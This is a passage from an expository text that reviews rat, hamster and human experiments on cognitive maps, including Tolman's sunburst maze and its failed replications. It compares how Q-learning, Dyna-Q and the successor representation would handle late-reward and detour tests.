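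The insight maze tests for that knowledge, but only on paths the rats already know. Singer, Abroms and Zentall (2006) point out in *Formation of a Simple Cognitive Map by Rats* that Tolman and Honzik's rats had already used all three paths, so the experiment did not test whether they could choose a new one.

### The sunburst maze

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested rats on that problem in 1946. They trained 56 female rats to cross a round table, enter a short walled alley and follow a raised runway through several right-angled turns to a food box. The only light in the room came from a desk lamp behind the food. Each rat made only five full runs before the test.

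For the test, the experimenters removed the food box, blocked the alley and attached 18 straight arms radiating from the table, 10 degrees apart. Arm 6 ended very close to where the food had been. Each rat had one test of up to six minutes, and the arm it followed to the end counted as its choice.

Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took arm 6. The experimenters counted choices among only 12 of the arms, so random choice would have put four or five rats on each. The next most popular was arm 1, at the edge of the array on the food side, with nine rats. Fewer than 10% took arm 9 or 10, on either side of the blocked alley, although a rat with a habit of running up the alley should have preferred the arms most like that alley. Tolman and his colleagues concluded that the rats had learned where the food was and had worked out the shortest way there. They thought the other rats would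 have done the same with more training.

Almost two-thirds of the rats chose an arm other than the one that led most directly to the goal, although Macmillan's *Cognitive Maps*, a textbook figure, describes the rats as "typically" choosing the most direct arm.

The choices were also less immediate than the usual account suggests. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026), a review of the experiment and its successors, notes that every rat tried the old alley first, then went around the edge of the table at least once and explored more than one arm. The average rat took three and a half minutes to choose. The six arms on the left were shorter than the others because the room was too small, and when a rat chose one of these, the experimenters recorded its next choice instead. The shorter arms led away from the food, so this rule biased the results towards the food side.

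### Attempts to repeat the result

A year later, Gentry, Brown and Kaplan made the first attempt at replication. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, reports that they used the same maze and procedure, except that all the arms were full length. No rat took arm 6, and 37.5% took arm 9 or 10. Kim's percentages imply a group of 24 rats. If each rat had a 36% chance of taking arm 6, none of the 24 would take it in about one in 45,000 experiments.

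Birch and Korn (1958) shortened the left-hand arms as Tolman had, which removed the one obvious difference. Only seven of their 12 rats made a final choice, and none chose arms 5, 6 or 7. They also counted each time a rat put its whole body into an arm, and more than half of these entries were into the four arms nearest the old alley.

More training, which Tolman had suggested, did not help either. After nine extra runs, 30% of another group of Gentry's rats took arm 9 or 10, and again none took arm 6. Birch and Korn gave their rats 20 extra runs without producing shortcuts.

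In 1948, Gentry, Brown and Lee trained 80 rats in a maze with eight choice points to make sure that they learned the route. After 11 days, the rats averaged about a third of an error per run. The experimenters then blocked the route and offered ten new arms. More than half of the rats took one of the two arms closest to the blocked path, although these pointed away from the food. Only 5% took the arm that led towards the food, about as many as took each of the remaining arms.

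Duvelle and Grieves collected 13 published studies, including the original, on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. They divided these into 47 experiments and classified each by the arm that subjects chose most often, if they chose any more often than chance:

| Most common choice | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| An arm next to the training path | 32% |
| No preference | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
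| An arm with no special feature | 13% |
| An arm that a light or other cue marked | 6% |
| An outermost arm | 6% |

The 17% covers 47 experiments that were not exact repeats, because researchers sometimes moved the light or the starting point, or changed the maze. Still, the positive results are weak. One came from a group of four blind rats. In Harley's study, rats preferred the shortcut in one experiment, where it was also next to the training path, but not in a second. None of the six studies published in the 20 years after the original found a preference for the shortcut.

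Duvelle and Grieves considered several reasons why Tolman's rats might have been different. The rats came from strains that another Berkeley psychologist, Robert Tryon, had bred for good or bad performance in mazes, and they had spent 18 days in Tryon's maze before the experiment. They may have followed scent trails on the arms, or gone towards the sound and smell of other rats. A year later, Ritchie found that rats in the same laboratory were heading for their home cages, which stood in a fixed place in the room. None of these differences explains the failures on its own. For example, Ritchie later used rats descended from Tryon's strains, and they did not take the shortcut.

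This leaves the 1946 result unexplained. It may have come from some feature of the room that nobody recorded, or from luck. Either way, it is poor evidence that rats can work out new shortcuts.

### The lamp as a beacon

Critics of the original experiment, Delmore among them, have usually concentrated on the lamp. Duvelle and Grieves call running towards such a cue beaconing.

Tolman and his colleagues had anticipated the objection. On the last stretch of the training path, the rats saw the lamp straight ahead, while from arm 6 they saw it about 50 degrees to one side. If they had treated these two views as equivalent, they should also have chosen arms 5 and 7 more often than most other arms, because the lamp looked almost the same from there as from arm 6, but they did not.

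Gentry and his colleagues used the same fact against Tolman. Arms 5 and 7 also ended near the food, and all the arms looked alike, so rats with only a rough sense of where the food was should often have picked one of those two by mistake. The sharp peak at arm 6 implies either that the rats had learned the direction very precisely in five runs or that the peak arose by chance.

Wilson and Wilson (2018) tested people in a virtual copy of the maze, with 20 in each condition. Kim reports that when the light stayed at the goal, four people took arm 6, more than took any other arm. When the whole maze was evenly lit, one person took arm 6 and seven took arm 9 or 10. When the experimenters moved the light to the other side before the test, three people took arm 14, which was on that side. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that people used the light when they could and otherwise chose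 an arm near the old path.

Rats still chose arms 9 and 10 most often when Gentry's group moved the lamp to the end of arm 14 and, in another experiment, when the group replaced the bulb with a much brighter one. The lamp is a good reason not to trust the original inference, but it cannot easily explain why Tolman's rats took arm 6 and the rats in the close replications, which also had a lamp, did not.

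### Arms next to the old path

The preference for arms beside the old path is much easier to reproduce. Harley reported that 126 rats in a circular version of the maze chose an adjacent arm 90% of the time. In other experiments, rats chose an adjacent arm even when it led away from the food, and took the next closest arm when the experimenters removed the adjacent ones.

David Olton, a critic of the original experiment, pointed out in 1979 that a sensible animal might do this on purpose, to get around the blockage and rejoin the path it knows. If so, rats should prefer whichever adjacent arm is more likely to cross the old path. Duvelle and Grieves found no such preference across the experiments. They think the rats were mostly repeating a response they had learned at the table, such as heading north.

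That cannot be the whole explanation, because Gentry's group found that untrained rats also favoured the adjacent arms, at least while the old alley was in place. The alley had walls, and small animals like to stay close to walls. In most versions of the maze, the adjacent arms were also in the middle of the array.

Young and his colleagues (1967) found that another learned response, a habit of turning one way, can look like a shortcut. They put the light inside a closed maze, so that rats could not see out. The rats still favoured arms on the food side, which seemed to support Tolman. But the training path had more right turns than left, and the food was on the right. When the experimenters added a section to the path to balance the turns, the preference disappeared.

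### Bennett's criteria

Bennett's 1996 paper, which argued that an apparently new shortcut usually has a simpler explanation, led later researchers to adopt stricter conditions. In Singer and colleagues' version, evidence of a cognitive map has to meet these requirements:

- The path is new to the animal.
- When a familiar route is blocked, the animal finds another efficiently and not by trial and error.
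- Path integration cannot produce the result on its own.
- The animal cannot simply follow landmarks or other external cues to the goal.

Grieves and Dudchenko found in 2013 that rats failed to take a novel shortcut but could take one they had travelled before.

Path integration is hard to exclude because researchers disagree about how much it includes. In the narrow sense, it only leads the animal back to where it started, so it cannot produce a shortcut between two other places. In a broader sense, the animal also remembers the distance and direction from its starting point to each place it has visited. Suppose it has walked 3 metres east from its nest to one food site and, on another trip, 4 metres north from the nest to a second. By subtracting one of these vectors from the other, it can go straight from the first site to the second, 5 metres to the north-west, along a route it has never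 taken. If path integration includes this subtraction, the criterion excludes many cases that others would call using a map. Under the definition used here, a small set of remembered positions counts as a map if the animal can combine them to find new routes, however it measured them.

Chapuis and Varlet (1987) walked Alsatian dogs on a lead from a starting point to one hidden piece of food and back, then to another piece about 30 degrees to the side and back. Once released, the dogs went to the nearer food and then straight to the other. Singer and colleagues regard this as better evidence of a map than the early rat experiments, but note that nobody can remove every landmark from an open field. The same doubt applies to Harten and colleagues' (2020) finding that bats fly home by new, direct routes.

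Path integration is easily confused with the use of a cognitive map. *Rodent maze studies*, a recent review, describes Tolman's rats as having worked out the shortest path from the relation between start and goal, and says this is also known as path integration. Bennett, however, counted path integration among the explanations that an experimenter had to rule out before concluding that an animal had a map. He thought no study had ruled them all out, and recommended that researchers stop using the term "cognitive map".

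### Four runs on a linking path

Researchers can also test for a map by varying what animals have had a chance to learn while keeping the test the same. Chapuis, Durup and Thinus-Blanc (1987), in *The role of exploratory experience in a shortcut task by golden hamsters*, did this with four tables, A, B, C and D, hidden from one another by cardboard screens. For eight days, some hamsters ran back and forth for hazelnuts between A and B, and separately between C and D, while others had a different pairing. The experimenters carried the hamsters from one pair to the other, so the animals had no experience of any connection between the pairs.

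On the ninth day, 26 of the hamsters made four runs on a new path between B and C, while the other 20 did not. All of them then had the same test. For example, the experimenters showed a hamster the food on table D and then put the hamster on table A. It could go directly to D by a new path, take a new diagonal path to C, or start along the familiar path to B and go the long way round.

Half of the hamsters with linking experience took the shortcut, compared with 15% of the others. The next day, the figures were 77% and 45%. The linking path gave hamsters information they could use to fit the two halves of the layout together, although it was not part of the shortcut and did not touch the table at either end of the shortcut.

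The room had windows, doors and cabinets, so the experiment does not meet the criterion on landmarks. But both groups could see the same room, so landmarks alone would not explain the difference between them.

A more worrying possibility is that the four runs only taught the hamsters that new paths are safe and lead to food. The control group met its first unfamiliar path in the test itself, and improved a good deal after one try. If this were the whole explanation, the experienced hamsters should also have readily taken the diagonal, which was just as new. Only 15% of them took it in the first test, compared with 10% of the control group. This suggests that experience with new paths was not the whole explanation, though a matched control group given four runs on a new path that did not link the two halves would have been a better test.

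Experiments with Maier's three-table task also suggest that animals need to experience the connections between places. A rat explores three tables and the runways between them, eats on one table and then has to return to it from another. Ellen, Soteres and Wages (1984) let rats explore the apparatus in pieces on successive days. Rats that explored two tables and the runway between them each day could solve the problem, but rats that explored one table and one runway a day could not, even though they had also visited every part of the apparatus before the test.

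### A shortcut without visible landmarks

Singer and colleagues designed experiments with laboratory rats to meet Bennett's criteria. Their maze had three arms, each ending in a goal box. The boxes in the middle arm and one side arm always held food, but the third box never did. In the test, doors closed both side arms at the entrance. The rat went up the middle arm, ate, and found two short alleys open for the first time. One led to the side box that had always held food, and the other to the one that never had.

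As controls, the experimenters hid the room with a translucent cover, rotated the maze before every session and washed it after every training trial. They also placed food under a false floor in both side boxes so that smell would not help the rats. Both boxes held food during the tests, so the rats could not learn the correct answer from the tests themselves.

In the first experiment, the arms all looked alike, and ten rats chose the correct alley 49% of the time, about what guessing would produce. In the second, the experimenters lined one side arm with sheet metal and the other with wire mesh. The rats could not see the linings from the middle box when they chose. On the first test, 15 of 20 rats chose correctly, which would happen by chance about one time in 27. Over all nine tests, they were correct 62.4% of the time.

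Singer and colleagues argue that path integration cannot explain the results of the two experiments. The distances and turns were the same in both, so rats that tracked only their own movements should have succeeded in both. The rats succeeded only when the arms had distinctive surfaces, which suggests that they used the surfaces as landmarks to organise a map.

The surfaces were not the only difference between the experiments, which weakens this argument. The rats in the second experiment were also much younger and received 30 extra training trials after they had learned the task, and the experimenters shut them in the empty arm for 30 seconds whenever they made a mistake. The extra training or the confinement could have helped them use path integration, or given them a stronger reason to avoid one side. Rats that made more mistakes during the extra trials, and so spent more time shut in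 the wrong arm, did better on the tests. A group given all the same training in plain arms would have shown whether the surfaces were responsible.

Even so, this is better evidence for a new shortcut than the sunburst maze provides, because most of the rats chose correctly on the first test with no beacon in view. The ability it shows is very modest, since there were only two alleys and a quarter of the rats chose the wrong one.

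The table lists the main explanations other than a cognitive map for the results of these experiments, with the control that would rule out each one. Researchers have used some of these controls, but not all.

| Test | Simpler explanation | Control that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Insight maze | The rat takes the next strongest habit | Block the stretch that paths 1 and 2 share, so that habit predicts the wrong path |
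| Insight maze | The rat confuses the entrance of path 2 with its unpleasant exit | Make the two ends look different |
| Sunburst maze | The rat runs towards the lamp | Use even lighting, or move the lamp before the test |
| Sunburst maze | The rat repeats the turn it made most often in training | Balance left and right turns on the training path |
| Sunburst maze | The rat follows scent trails or heads for its home cage | Wash and rotate the whole maze, and remove the cages |
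| Shortcuts outdoors | The animal has used the path before, or sees a familiar landmark | Track the animal from the start, and test it where it cannot see the landmark |
| Linking path | Extra runs make the animal more willing to try new paths | Give the control group the same number of runs on a new path that links nothing |
| Three-arm maze | The rat uses path integration or has had more training | Give rats with plain arms the same training, including the confinement |

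## Which learning algorithms pass Tolman's tests

Experimenters must infer what a rat has learned from its choices, but they can inspect what an algorithm has stored and predict which of Tolman's tests it should pass. Three reinforcement learning algorithms are useful here because they store different things. Q-learning stores the values of actions. Dyna-Q stores those values and a transition model. The successor representation is a stored forecast of which places the learner will visit later.

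A maze with five places is enough to tell the learning algorithms apart. From the start, S, the learner can go to A or B. A leads straight to the goal, G. B leads to C, and C leads to G, so the route through B is one step longer. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The learner first explores the maze with no food in it. The experimenter then puts the learner in G and lets it eat there, as Buxton did with his rats, and returns it to S. Being in G is now worth 1, but moving between places never brings a reward in itself.

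### Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is model-free. For every action *a* in every state *s*, it stores a number Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward to come if the learner takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each step, it applies the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action a′ available in the new state s′. The reward r, the discount γ and the correction size α are the same as in the restaurant example. The prediction error, in square brackets, is also the same except that it now uses the values of actions.

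The stored values stay at zero until there is a reward, as on the newcomer's evening walks. The meal gives G a value of 1 but changes nothing at S, where the turns towards A and B are still both worth 0, so the learner has to guess. Each later trip carries the value back by one step. If α is 1, the first trip through A sets the value of the step from A to G at 0.9, and the second raises the value of the turn towards A to 0.81. On the longer route, the turn towards B reaches its final value of 0.729 only on the third trip.

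Many versions of Q-learning learn faster than this because they add an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions that lets the learner use one error to update the values of all of them. If a learner with a trace happens to take the longer route on its first trip after the meal, and the trace fades only by the discount, that trip can raise the value of the turn towards B from 0 to 0.729.

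This weakens the argument that a rat could not learn much about a maze with 14 junctions from one meal. However, the always-fed rats could have used a trace too, and they still learned slowly. A trace also can't help a learner that the experimenter puts directly in G, because it took no steps to get there. And the learner in the example would keep taking the longer route, because its turn towards A is still worth 0.

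### Planning with a transition model

A transition model of this maze has five entries: S to A, S to B, A to G, B to C, and C to G. The learner can fill them all in while exploring. Once it knows that G is worth 1, it can work backwards, giving each state the value of its best available action:

V(s) = max[r + γV(s′)]

If an action can lead to several states, the learner averages over them according to their probabilities. Here each action has one result, so four updates are enough:

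1. A leads to G, so A is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
2. C also leads to G, so C is worth 0.9.
3. B leads to C, so B is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
4. S leads to A, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or to B, which gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The better option makes S worth 0.81.

The learner goes to A on its first attempt, so it has immediate competence. The order of the updates matters, because if the learner had updated S first, both options would still have been worth 0 and that update would have changed nothing.

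Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, described a way to mix this kind of planning with ordinary trial and error. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, called the general design Dyna. The version that uses Q-learning, Dyna-Q, repeats three operations:

1. Take an action in the world and apply the Q-learning rule to the result.
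2. Record in the transition model where the action led and what reward it brought.
3. Pick a state and an action at random, look up the predicted result in the model, and apply the same rule as if the step had just happened. Do this *k* times.

Dyna-Q makes its imagined updates in random order, so it usually needs more than four. For the value of G to reach S by the short route, the program has to draw the step from A to G and later the step from S to A. With five steps in the model and α = 1, this takes ten draws on average. The chance of it happening is 62% within ten draws and 99% within thirty.

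A Dyna-Q learner that has explored the whole maze can still fail the late-reward test if the experimenter returns it to S before it has made enough updates. Its transition model is correct, but the values it uses to choose actions are still zero. Martinet and colleagues' simulated rats failed in a similar way when the signal from the food faded before it reached the junction. A learner can also pass without a separate model if it makes the same updates by replaying a complete record of its past steps. Trappe used Dyna-Q as a baseline for the phasor agents.

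### The successor representation

In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) proposed storing something between a list of values and a transition model. Temporal difference learning means learning from prediction errors like the one above. Dayan argued that a learner should treat two states as similar if similar states follow them, and showed how it could learn to describe states this way using the same kind of error.

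The description is a table with an entry M(s, j) for every pair of states. The entry is the number of visits to state j that the learner can expect after starting in s, with later visits counting for less. A visit after one step counts for 0.9, a visit after two steps for 0.81, and so on. After each step from s to s′, the learner updates the whole row for s:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + α[I(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)]

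Here I(s = j) is 1 if s and j are the same state and 0 otherwise. The rule has the same form as the rule for values but counts visits to j instead of reward, so it works without any food.

Suppose the learner chose A and B equally often while it explored, and that each trip ended at G. After enough trips, its table looks like this:

| From | S | A | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.77 |
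| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To get the value of a state, the learner multiplies each forecast in its row by the reward R(j) in that state and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, j) R(j)

When the learner finds food in G, R(G) changes from 0 to 1. This immediately makes A worth 0.9 and B worth 0.81, so the learner goes to A without any planning. If the food had been in C, the same table would have made B worth 0.9 and A worth 0, and the learner would have gone to B. The learner could therefore do what Seward's rats did, which was to eat in one of two end boxes and then choose the arm that led to that box.

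The table also depends on how the learner behaved during exploration. It gives S a value of 0.77, slightly less than the 0.81 found by planning, because it averages over both routes.

The difference can also change which option the learner chooses. Imagine that A also leads to a dead end, and that the exploring learner went there on nine out of ten visits to A. Its forecast of reaching G from A would be only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so it would prefer B once there was food in G. A model-based learner with the same experience would still choose A, because its model records where each action leads, not how often the learner took it. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* uses the successor representation to model latent learning partly because of this dependence on past behaviour.

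### Cutting the short route

Now suppose a wall closes the step from A to G after the learner has learned about the food in G. The table compares the values each learner gives A and B in the two tests. In the detour test, the Q-learner has already had enough rewarded trips to learn both routes. The Q-learner and the successor representation have not relearned anything since the wall appeared, while the transition model no longer includes the closed step.

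| Learner | Late reward: A, B | Choice | Detour: A, B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0, 0 | Guesses | 0.9, 0.81 | A |
| Successor representation | 0.9, 0.81 | A | 0.9, 0.81 | A |
| Transition model | 0.9, 0.81 | A | 0, 0.81 | B |

With the closed step removed, backward updates set A's value to 0 and leave B's at 0.81, so S is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The successor representation has no separate entry for the step from A to G, so the learner cannot delete it. The learner has to make new trips to correct every forecast that depends on that step, including those for S.

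Relearning doesn't take long in this maze. If each trip to A now ends at the wall and α is 0.1, the forecast of G from A falls from 0.9 to 0.81 after one trip, which makes A and B equal, and to 0.73 after two. If α is 1, one trip is enough. But the wall here is right next to the first place the learner can choose. If it were further away, the correction would have to travel back one place at a time.

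In the insight maze, an agent that uses a successor representation still prefers path 2 to path 3 after running up path 1 to the block, which is the same mistake a model-free learner makes. The run corrects the agent's predictions only for the places on path 1, whatever the value of α.

To pass a late-reward test, a learner needs to know which places eventually lead to the goal. A detour test like the insight maze also requires it to know the individual steps in each route, so that it can remove one and work out what remains. A learner can therefore pass the first test and fail the second. This is why the successor representation can explain most of the positive results with rats that ate or received a shock in one part of a maze they already knew, but can't on its own explain the insight maze results.

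*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites experiments by Momennejad and colleagues in which people, somewhat like a learner with a successor representation, found it harder to adjust when the connections between states changed. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) describe a family of methods that start from the successor representation but use prediction errors to approximate what a model-based learner does.

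### Sutton's blocking and shortcut mazes

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested Dyna learners in small grid mazes. Each learner could move up, down, left or right. Entering the goal earned it a reward of 1 and returned it to the start.

The first maze was a fixed 6 by 9 grid. Sutton used Dyna-AHC, a version that stores the value of each place separately from the tendency to take each action there. Without planning, each trip taught the learner only one more step of the route. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it had worked out good moves for much of the maze by the middle of the second trip, and it was usually taking the shortest path by the fourth. The learner got no reward until the end of the first trip, so that trip was in effect unrewarded exploration. Its rapid improvement afterwards looks a lot like that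 of the rats Tolman and Honzik began feeding only partway through their experiment.

Sutton then changed the maze while the learner was running. In the blocking maze, he closed a short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. He compared Dyna-AHC with two versions of Dyna-Q, each of which made ten imagined steps for every real one, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Both versions of Dyna-Q reliably found the new path after about 800 steps. Dyna-AHC was learning a transition model too, but it couldn't turn that model into different behaviour quickly enough, and it got almost no further reward in the 2,000 steps after the change.

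Eight hundred steps is also a long time to find a detour. A model-based learner in the insight maze can change its route as soon as it meets the block because its model already includes the alternatives. In Sutton's maze, the alternative opened only when the old path closed, so the learner's model could not include it and the learner had to find it by searching. The experiment shows that Dyna-Q can recover from a change, but it doesn't test whether a learner can choose a known detour on the first attempt.

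In the shortcut maze, only a long path was open for the first 3,000 steps. Sutton then opened a shorter path without closing the long one. Of the three learners, only one version of Dyna-Q found the shortcut.

The five-place maze shows why. Suppose the learner once pushed against a wall at S and didn't move, and the wall later becomes a door leading straight to G. According to the model, pushing there still leaves the learner at S, which is worth 0.81, so the action is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Going to A is worth 0.81. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated value goes to A and reaches the goal every time, so it never gets evidence that its model is out of date. More planning doesn't help, because every imagined push against the wall gives the old result. The learner would discover a new block, however, because it would run into it on its usual route.

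The successful version, Dyna-Q+, adds a bonus to the reward in the update rule:

r + ε√n

Here n is the number of steps since the learner last tried that action in that state, and ε is a small constant. If we ignore the bonuses on other actions and set ε to 0.01, the bonus for pushing at the wall makes up the difference of 0.081 after 66 steps. The learner then tries the wall and finds the door. Sutton also had the planning process include actions that the learner had never tried, so the bonus for a distant untried action could spread back through the model and draw the learner towards it.

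Dyna-Q+ keeps checking actions that turn out to be useless, and it earned reward slightly more slowly than ordinary Dyna-Q before the shortcut opened. Sutton notes that it would eventually do worse in a maze that never changed, and suggests that another learning process could adjust ε to how often the environment changes.

Dyna-Q+ finds the shortcut by trying it. A rat in the sunburst maze had to choose among new arms before it knew where they led, and none of these algorithms can make that choice from its stored table.

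A learner might pass Tolman's tests if it built its map from reusable parts, such as walls, openings and the position of the goal, and used general knowledge about how the parts fit together. When it found food, it would add the goal to a layout it had already put together, which would be enough for latent learning. When a wall opened, it would replace the wall with an opening in its map and could work out where the opening led before going through it. It could still make mistakes, for example if it had put the parts together wrongly while exploring.

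### Rats and people in a changing maze

The algorithms differ most in how they respond to change, so a maze that keeps changing is a good way to compare them with animals. For *Predictive Maps in Rats and Humans for Spatial Navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) built such a maze for nine rats and a virtual copy for 18 people. The maze was a ten-by-ten square of platforms, which the experimenters could remove one at a time to leave gaps. The goal was always on the same unmarked platform. A black curtain along one side was the only fixed cue to direction.

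The rats and people first learned to find the goal with every platform in place. Both then went through the same 25 layouts, with ten 45-second trials at most on each, starting from a different platform each time. On each layout, later starting points required longer and more winding routes. The reward was chocolate milk for the rats and a gold star worth money for the people. Fog along the floor of the virtual maze limited people's view to the neighbouring platforms.

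The researchers compared their routes with those of three algorithms:

- The model-free learner used Q-learning with an eligibility trace.
- The model-based learner kept a record of which platforms were present, corrected it as it moved around, and calculated the shortest route at every step.
- The third learner used a successor representation, also with an eligibility trace.

All three algorithms started with the best policy for the complete square. To measure the fit, the researchers made each algorithm follow the path that a rat or person had taken and calculated the probability it assigned to each move. They used the learning rate and discount that best fit each individual.

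The successor representation gave the best fit on 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. The model-free learner gave the worst fit overall. The researchers also ran each algorithm 100 times for every rat and person, letting it choose its own routes. The successor representation's routes were closest in shape and position to those the rats and people took.

The model-based learner reached the goal more often than the other algorithms and the rats, although it was not the best match for behaviour. It also beat the people on the first five trials of a layout, but not on the last five. The model-free learner got worse over the ten trials, as the starting points got harder. People's success rates were most like those of the model-based learner, but most of their individual moves fitted the successor representation better.

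The one exception was the first five trials of each layout, when people's paths were closer to those of the model-based learner. Early trials matter most in a detour test, so this is some evidence that people plan when a layout is new. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that people later save effort by relying on what they have stored. The starting points also changed over the ten trials, so it is hard to separate the effect of experience from the effect of longer routes.

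The best-fitting learning rates for the successor representation were high, ranging from 0.77 to 1 for people and from 0.70 to 0.91 for rats. At a rate of 0.9, one trip to the wall in the five-place maze would cut the forecast of G from 0.9 to 0.09. A successor representation that learns this fast replaces most of an old forecast when it revisits a place, so it avoids many of the mistakes that a slower one would repeat.

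The result shows which of three algorithms fits best, but others might fit better. The model-based learner never forgot a platform and always found the shortest route according to its record, so even a rat that planned would have differed from it if the rat had a poor memory or looked only a few steps ahead. The algorithms were always given their exact location, while the rats and people had to work theirs out from the curtain. Rats also choose routes for reasons other than length, such as staying near an edge. The researchers left replay out of all three algorithms so that each would give the same values every time.

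### Detours with uncertain losses

*The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer, 2017) reports a different result for people in a smaller maze. Participants used arrow keys to cross an on-screen grid of four by seven cells. They gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost one point for most moves. A few cells usually carried a larger penalty, up to 75 points, but one time in five the penalty was only the usual point. The shortest path was therefore often a bad choice. Participants could not see these cells or the walls, and had to learn about both by moving around.

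Participants had six practice blocks of 20 trials without pay, with the start and goal in different places each time, and then one paid block with every path open. After that, the experimenters closed the best path on about a third of the trials. Participants had been told that an accident might block a road, but they discovered a closure only when they reached it. They then had to go back and choose among the other paths.

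Most participants chose well. In the first experiment, the shorter detour was worth 38.8 points on average and the longer one 48, and 17 of 19 people reliably took the longer one. In the second, which had more paths and more uncertain losses, 27 of 36 people found the best detour, seven settled on the next best, and two did not re-plan. In the third, the start and goal kept changing during the test. Five of the 32 participants could find the best path when it was open but not the best detour when that path was closed.

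Fakhari and colleagues compared 12 models of these choices. They fitted each model's parameters to the practice blocks only, then used them to predict choices in the test. This makes it harder for a model to score best just because it is flexible enough to fit the test data.

A mixture of a successor representation and a model-based learner fitted the practice blocks best in the third experiment and was among the best in the other two, but it predicted the test blocks poorly. Nothing had changed during practice, so the fitting process gave almost all the weight to the successor representation and left little of the planning that detours needed. The model-based learner predicted the test blocks best in the second and third experiments. The evidence for this was modest in the second, where the researchers estimated a 0.57 probability that it was the best of the leading models, and overwhelming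 in the third.

In the first experiment, a successor representation that simply looked for the shortest path did best, even though it was bad at detours. When the best path was closed, it still gave a probability of 0.63 to moving into the closed path and only 0.08 to going back, the correct move. The model-based learner gave the closed path a probability of 0.03. The successor representation probably did best because the comparison covered all 40 trials, and the best path was open on 27 of them. A model can do well on an average like this while failing on the trials that test for a map.

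The two studies found different algorithms to fit people best, but their participants faced different problems. In de Cothi and colleagues' maze, each layout lasted for ten trials, so what people relearned on one trial helped on the next. In Fakhari and colleagues' grid, a path closed on one trial was often open on the next, so a learner that changed its forecasts after every block would often have been wrong. The participants had also been told in advance that paths might be blocked. People may well use both methods, and rely more on planning when they expect changes that won't last. Fakhari and colleagues suggest a model that switches to planning when something unexpected happens, but did not fit one.

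### How exploration changes what a learner stores

So far, the learner in the example has explored every part of the maze. A real learner may miss some of it, especially if it has already found a reward. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated copy of the branching labyrinth that Rosenberg and colleagues used with mice. The copy had 127 places, with water at one of the end points.

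Each of their agents was a neural network that learned to predict where each move would take it and how likely it was to find water there. When exploring, it chose moves that it expected to reduce its uncertainty. When seeking reward, it spread the predicted reward back through the connections it had seen, much as the four backward updates do, and followed the highest values. The agents differed only in *p*, the chance at each exploring step of switching to seeking reward. After switching, an agent sought reward until it reached the water, and then had to explore for seven steps.

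Agents that explored more predicted the results of moves more accurately and had more orderly internal states. States for nearby depths in the maze tended to lie near each other, and the network represented moves towards the end points separately from moves back to the entrance. Agents that more often sought reward saw less of the maze, and their internal states were less orderly.

Agents reached the water fastest when p was between about 0.025 and 0.05. At higher values, agents sought reward more, but they started to follow reward maps that were still wrong and then did not explore enough to correct them. Many agents with the highest values of p never identified the right end point.

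Agents that only explored, with p at zero, had the best knowledge of the maze but took a long time to reach the water because they never tried to, which again shows the difference between learning and performance. An experimenter could run a late-reward test by letting such an agent explore a maze without water, adding the water, and then switching the agent to seeking reward. Shilova and colleagues kept p fixed for each agent and had water in the maze throughout, so their time-to-reward results do not show how well the pure explorers could have used what they had learned.

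When the same network was trained on the recorded paths of real mice, it developed more orderly internal states from the paths of mice that had spread their visits more evenly over the labyrinth. This is a correlation, because the researchers could not control how the mice explored, and it concerns the network's internal states, not the mice's. Still, it suggests that two animals given the same time in a maze can have quite different opportunities to learn its layout, which would affect any later test with a detour or a new goal.

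## Extra training time and extra updates as rival explanations

An agent that explores a maze and then replays its experience has had more training time, made more updates and done more computation than an agent that only explores. If a learner without a map would improve as much given the same extra time, updates and computation, the improvement is not evidence for a map.

Experimenters can count everything an artificial agent does and give two agents exactly the same experience, which is impossible with rats, but they still have to decide what to count.

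### Five budgets

"More training" can mean more of at least five things:

- *Environment steps* are the actions an agent takes in the maze. Each one can bring new information.
- *Offline time* is the time an agent spends away from the maze between exploring it and taking the test.
- *Number of updates* counts the changes to stored values or weights, whether they come from new experience or old. A neural network often learns from a batch of steps in one update, so the size of the batch matters too.
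- *Information in the updates* is what they are about: true steps or false ones, this maze or another, with the goal or without it.
- *Planning at test* is the computation an agent does after the goal appears or the path closes, and before it acts.

Suppose two agents each take 1,000 steps in a maze and make one update per step. One then makes 9,000 more updates from its record of those steps. An experimenter can truthfully report that both had the same amount of experience, although one has made ten times as many updates.

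Researchers in reinforcement learning often report only the number of environment steps. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) defines sample efficiency as learning effective behaviour from as few interactions with the environment as possible. This is a sensible measure for a robot, because each movement takes time and money, but a very sample-efficient agent may have made a very large number of updates.

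Offline time matters more for animals than for programs, because a rat left in its cage overnight sleeps, forgets and gets hungry, while an idle program's stored values usually stay the same.

Extra updates are a limited explanation for results in a late-reward test, because if a model-free learner's values start at zero, even 9 million updates without reward will leave them there.

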